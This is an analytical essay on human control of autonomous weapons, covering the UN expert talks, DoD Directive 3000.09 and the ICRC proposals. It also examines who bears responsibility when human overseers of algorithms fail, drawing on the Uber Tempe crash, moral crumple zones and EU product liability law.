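Speed makes human control especially hard in missile defence. Some of these systems already work entirely by themselves, according to Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (2026). Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, flying at 900 metres a second. The ship's gun has to open fire by the time the missile is 4 km away, about 12 seconds after detection. If the system needs four seconds to confirm the detection, eight seconds are left to approve the shot. If four missiles arrive together, an officer who approves each shot has two seconds per missile, not much more than Cigna's doctors spent on each claim.

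US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, adopted in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the UN experts in 2018 that this judgment doesn't require manual control, and that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. On this view, an officer can exercise her judgment when she switches the system on.

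The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts systems like the ship's if they fire only at objects, an operator can stop them, and they protect a crewed ship or base against very fast or very numerous attacks. Every autonomous weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

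The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft by the UN experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it can't significantly change its mission parameters on its own, for example by learning during combat. The officer could comply by activating the gun for a two-hour passage, against incoming missiles only, with a cap of 20 engagements.

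"Meaningful human control" is a less definite standard. It could require a considered decision on every shot, but then the ship couldn't defend itself. It could also mean that an officer understands the system, chooses when to use it and can stop it, in which case the gun is acceptable. The broader reading makes more sense here, because approving a shot in two seconds would give the officer no real control.

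So all three wordings can allow the ship's gun, and the harder disagreements are about weapons that find and attack people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The maker has reasons to advertise, and in August 2026 Digi.no still described such attacks as unconfirmed. But the maker's description shows the kind of weapon that governments would have to permit or forbid.

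### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that doesn't depend on anybody approving each action. They adapted it from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for what they do. It has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
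- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do, and understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

On the ship, the officer's reasons include protecting her crew and sparing airliners. If the gun reacts only to speed and heading, it may fire at an airliner in trouble that dives towards the ship. The system then fails the tracking condition, because the presence of passengers makes no difference to what it does. It also fails the tracing condition if neither the officer nor the engineers knew that it could make this mistake.

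Human approval of each shot is neither necessary for meeting the two conditions nor enough to guarantee either one. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base there, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time, and the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system.

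The main objection to the two conditions is that neither is easy to verify. Testers can check whether a weapon holds fire only in the situations they have thought of. To be 95% confident that it misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, and the result might not hold once an enemy changed tactics. Nor can anyone directly observe whether an officer understands a system, and a training certificate shows only that she took the course. A foreign government would have even less evidence, because no army will let a rival inspect its targeting software.

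Defenders can fairly reply that the definition is meant to guide designers, who have access to the software. But its conditions are a poor basis for a treaty, because the parties would have to judge one another's conduct without that access.

### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes rules that are easier to check. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and to limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale. These limits resemble those set in advance for a software agent, or the approved operating area of a driverless vehicle.

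Such limits reduce risk even if nobody is watching the weapon. Suppose it has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong object in each engagement. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 4% if the commander caps it at four engagements, and about 63% if the cap is 100. A lower cap therefore limits how much damage these mistakes can do before a person looks at the results.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording very close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

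The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may attack to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and then go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

These proposals would also rule out some lawful attacks. An army couldn't send an autonomous weapon against a bridge that an enemy column was about to cross, because a bridge is a military target only because of its location or use. It also couldn't use one to defend a remote base against an infantry assault. People would still die under the proposed rules, because the ban depends on what the weapon looks for, and a weapon that looks for tanks could still kill their crews.

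| Standard | Ship's gun against missiles | Ten drones that hunt soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Acceptable on the broader reading | Disputed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Possible after senior review |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Allowed within set limits | Not banned outright, but states should restrict use to "military objects" |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed within set limits | Banned |

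### What the experts agreed in September

Since 2023, the UN expert group's mandate had been to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). That wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as those that didn't. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a separate United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the adoption that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A purely defensive purpose therefore wouldn't exclude the ship's gun. The gun would probably be covered if it could shoot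 down a crewed aircraft by itself, as the Patriot might have, but might not be if it could hit only missiles.

The definition may also be very broad. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Without those words, a distant sensor could count as part of a weapon merely because it can supply data for an attack, and states might then have to review it as a weapon.

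The wording on control also changed. According to the ICRC's paper, the draft before the last session required "human judgement and control". On the final day, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. In the second phrase, "human" clearly describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that software may supply the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control, and to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

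*The Washington Post*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that wording on "predictable and reliable" operation was removed in the last 15 hours of talks. Austria's delegate supported part of this account by publicly complaining, without naming any country, that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

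Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the words on control create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control. It also understood that a weapon may protect itself within limits a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, the ship's officer exercises enough control by setting the limits and switching the gun on.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By September, more than 70 states supported using the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide whether to start those negotiations.

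Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the week. A clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which during the night became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

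JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold, who favours binding rules, regards the result as a failure. The outcome goes slightly beyond the 2023 mandate, because states will now work on an instrument and not just its elements. But they haven't decided whether the instrument will be binding, and under the consensus rule a single state can block it.

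No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6 for a resolution calling on states to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against. Such resolutions aren't binding, but supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The states with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join, and the treaty wouldn't bind them if they didn't.

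### Why some governments oppose a treaty

Russia's delegate argued in September that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that there is no convincing reason for additional preventive bans. The delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. American officials have made a similar argument for years. A missile that can recognise a school bus in its last seconds of flight and turn away would be better than one that can't. A badly worded ban might prohibit both.

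Turkey wants to protect legitimate research and industry and doesn't want to share source code or training data. It isn't a party to the 1977 protocol that contains much of the modern law on targeting, and it fears that agreed wording could later count as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Governments also have reason to worry about cheating, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one that looks the same from outside. A state that kept its promise could then be at war with one that had secretly broken it.

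These are serious reasons, but they don't all count against the same treaty. Verification is difficult, which is a strong objection to a general duty of "control" but a weaker one to a ban on weapons that target people, because investigators can sometimes recover a drone and examine what it was programmed to look for. The claim that existing law is enough partly reflects a preference for a broad standard over a specific rule. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but a court applies that standard after people have died, whereas engineers would know beforehand what not to build if certain targets were banned.

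### Contract terms in place of a treaty

Without a treaty, the limits on American weapons come mainly from IHL and the Pentagon's own policy, and to a small extent from its suppliers' contracts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

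The Pentagon argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. This argument has some merit, since voters can't remove a company's managers. But it depends heavily on the word "lawful", and governments have failed to settle the law on autonomous weapons.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Under the terms it published, the military may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon has long distinguished from control. The restriction may therefore rule out very little, and the department can change its policy without asking OpenAI.

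## Who answers when a human overseer fails?

The officer beside a ship's automatic gun, the safety driver in a test car and the recruiter who confirms rejections can all stop a machine. They are also easy to blame if it does harm, because investigators can quickly identify the person who didn't stop it, while finding out who chose the software, set the workload or skipped the testing may take years. Some scholars think laws on human oversight make this worse.

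### The case against oversight requirements

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He cites experiments on automation bias and the record of American judges, who often overrode risk scores, typically to detain defendants the scores would have released. The oversight requirement then makes a faulty system easier to adopt, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but also defended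 it as only a "second opinion".

Courts can reason in the same way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply.

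The requirement also moves blame down the organisation. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and disciplined two officers. Yet he and the vendors had decided that detectives would use the software, which he himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

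Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software that Michigan used to accuse unemployed people of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, but review seems to have helped. Still, no agency should use a process that gets 44% of its accusations wrong, and Green explains well how a human reviewer can make such a process look acceptable.

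### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed "human error". Management had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and told workers to cut corners on valve tests, but these failures received less attention.

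Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technician couldn't have known about the overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already implicated the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anybody has studied the causes.

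Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but the two can coincide. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and her co-authors, the captain put the unreliable steering system into manual mode without knowing this removed safeguards. Neither helmsman noticed which station controlled the steering, because the display showed it in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences.

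### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at 45 mph and was about 110 metres away. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking. If a crash became unavoidable, Uber's software would not brake hard to reduce the impact but relied on Vasquez to do so. Vasquez was looking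 down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact, when the car was less than 20 metres from Herzberg.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter their loss of attention. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports.

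In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green finds the NTSB's ranking inexplicable. The car had already completed the test route 72 times without incident, so he considers the operator's loss of vigilance inevitable. On that view, the cause was a job that required more sustained attention than anyone could give. The ranking doesn't determine legal fault, and American law keeps the agency's reports out of civil suits for damages.

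Vasquez, Uber's employee, faced criminal charges over the crash, but the company did not. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers maintained that she had only been listening to a television show on her own phone while she read work messages on another. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

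Vasquez fits Elish's definition less well than the ship's captain does. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal that worked, and watching the road was her whole job. But only Uber could have kept a second person in the car or left the Volvo's braking on, and it could have foreseen that a lone observer would stop paying attention. Her fault doesn't reduce the company's, since both can be responsible for the same death. Prosecutors pursued only one of them. (British legislators have avoided this result for approved self-driving cars by giving the user-in-charge immunity for how the car drives.)

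### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Ben Green judges human overseers mainly by whether they improve decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price reply that lawmakers may want a human overseer for other reasons, and they describe nine roles. The examples below apply these roles to the supermarket's hiring software.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or results that don't suit the individual | A recruiter reverses a wrong rejection |
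| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | She sorts applications by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | She explains a rejection to the applicant |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | She hears the applicant before deciding |
| Accountability | Give others somebody to hold responsible | She signs each rejection |
| Stand-in | Show that the company has done something about the risk | The company's policy mentions a reviewer |
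| Friction | Slow the system down | Letters wait until she releases them |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | A union agreement keeps recruiters employed |
| Interface | Help people use the system | She enters data for applicants who struggle with the form |

Crootof and her co-authors want the law to specify the human overseer's role, because each role requires different powers. A recruiter who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who only justifies decisions needs to understand why the software produced a result, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone whose only function is to absorb liability needs neither the understanding nor the power.

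They use the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as a bad example because it divided duties between the company that built a system and the one that used it, leaving nobody responsible for how the person and the software worked together. The final Act is somewhat better, because Article 26 gives deployers their own duty to assign competent overseers. But Article 14 still gives overseers only the task of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An inspector can't tell from this whether a recruiter who listens carefully to every applicant but corrects few mistakes is doing what the law requires.

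Naming a role also doesn't help if it conflicts with another. Many American doctors have to consult a score that flags patients who may misuse opioids. They may overrule it, but those who do risk prosecution for overprescribing, so making doctors accountable discourages them from correcting the score. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) similarly complains that the AI Act requires somebody who can override a system, although workplaces penalise people who do.

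### Is a human decision worth some accuracy?

Some defenders of human decision-making believe reducing someone to a data profile is disrespectful, even if the software gets the right answer. They think a convicted person should hear the sentence from a judge who has considered the case, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better. Critics such as the legal scholar Tal Zarsky regard this view as outdated.

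A more modest argument is that a person can listen, consider unusual circumstances and respond to objections, which is more convincing because it depends on what the person does. A Cigna doctor who signed a refusal in about a second did none of these things, so the patient gained nothing from the doctor being human.

Using a human decision-maker to protect dignity can also lead to more errors. The benefits official in the earlier example raised the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 525 in 10,000. If dignity is the only reason for her role, 425 more people get the wrong decision for its sake, and a family that can't pay its rent may not feel respected. The office could instead offer a hearing to everyone it refuses, which would preserve most of the benefit to dignity while leaving the correct approvals alone. The case for a human judge in criminal sentencing is stronger, because a sentence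 also expresses society's condemnation, which a prediction can't do.

### Making institutions answer

Ben Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. The benefits office, for example, would have to show in writing that software is appropriate for the decision. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, and the less reliable the software, the smaller the software's role should be. If the office planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the job, first from experiments with ordinary volunteers and then from tests with its own officials. The public or an elected body would review the report and could refuse to let the office use the software. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

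This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. But councillors can approve a bad system because it saves money, and test results may not hold after the next software update. Green therefore also wants agencies to keep monitoring their reviewers. The proposal is harder to apply to private companies. A supermarket has no elected council to approve its systems, and under the AI Act most providers of hiring software assess their own products.

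*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies deal with the same problem in politicians through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux derives six principles from this: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts or other bodies, and work transparently.

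For the benefits office, this might mean that two officials review each disputed refusal, give written reasons and rotate to other work after a year. An outside body could check a sample of their decisions. Two officials would catch some mistakes that one would miss, but they cost more, and rotation removes people just as they have learned the system's weaknesses. Having several reviewers may also make it harder to say who was responsible. The arrangement seems most suitable for courts, welfare offices and police forces, where mistakes are serious and similar procedures already exist.

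Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have similarly suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. Britain's existing senior managers regime could support this approach. Under it, financial firms assign areas of responsibility to named executives. Regulators can penalise an executive if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

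It is fairer to hold an executive responsible than a clerk, because the executive can hire more reviewers, lower their workload or switch the software off. But "reasonable steps" is another open standard. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the Financial Conduct Authority's recent findings on good practice reveal little about what the regulator expects. Executive accountability also complements review of individual cases more than it replaces it. A refused borrower needs somebody who can correct her file this week, and threatening a director with a fine helps her only indirectly.

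### Strict liability and bans

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody was careless. Legislators then don't have to define good oversight, because the company has its own reasons to check whether reviewers prevent enough harm to justify their wages. The European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020, but the Commission didn't adopt it. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider also proposes shifting liability away from people in the loop, partly because contracts often limit what AI developers have to pay.

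The effect depends on whether victims claim. Suppose the supermarket owes €1,000 to each of the 140 qualified applicants it wrongly rejects, and that a proper review takes 108 hours at €40 an hour and catches 80% of the mistakes. The review costs €4,320. If every victim claims, it saves €112,000, so the chain will pay for it. If only 2% claim, it saves €2,240, and it is cheaper for the chain to skip the review and compensate the few who claim. Most rejected applicants would never learn that the software had made a mistake. Strict liability therefore works better for car crashes, where the victim knows about the injury and can usually identify the vehicle.

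Legislators can also ban a system. Green supports "red lines" for uses such as police facial recognition, which he thinks would violate civil liberties even if the software were accurate and the oversight good. Several American cities have banned this use. But a ban also removes the system's benefits and requires agreement about which uses are intolerable.

Banning every system that people can't oversee in operation would be a mistake. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve, and it saves lives because engineers tested it beforehand. A ban makes more sense when a system would be unacceptable without effective oversight and nobody can show that such oversight is possible.

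### EU liability law in December 2026

The EU has a new law on defective products but no special law on liability for AI. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue a company for carelessness. It would have let courts order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect an agreement.

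The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. The 1985 directive still governs older products. If a hospital's new AI system recommends ten times the correct radiation dose and a technician approves it, the injured patient can sue the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. She must still show that the product was defective and caused her injury.

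Several rules of evidence make this easier:

- Disclosure: if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
- Presumed defect: the court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply with the order, if the product had an obvious malfunction in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
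- Presumed cause: if the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- Technical complexity: if proof is still excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Article 14 of the AI Act could arguably count as a mandatory safety requirement once it applies. A screen that makes a tenfold overdose hard for technicians to spot might then help the patient prove her case.

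The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift blame onto the technician. Its liability to the patient isn't reduced because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. Victims have less protection when they were also the overseer. If a driver ignores a warning to watch the road and defective software steers her car into a wall, a court may reduce her compensation because of her own fault.

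This does little for a rejected job applicant. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, and under its recitals discrimination or purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so it usually wouldn't cover the supermarket unless the supermarket had substantially modified the software.

The applicant can still sue the supermarket under equality law or the GDPR. Article 82 of the GDPR requires a company that breaks data-protection rules to compensate people for the resulting damage, including distress, unless it proves it was in no way responsible. In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a company can't escape this liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake. If the supermarket's recruiter confirmed an unlawful rejection without reading it, the supermarket couldn't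 avoid liability just by blaming her.
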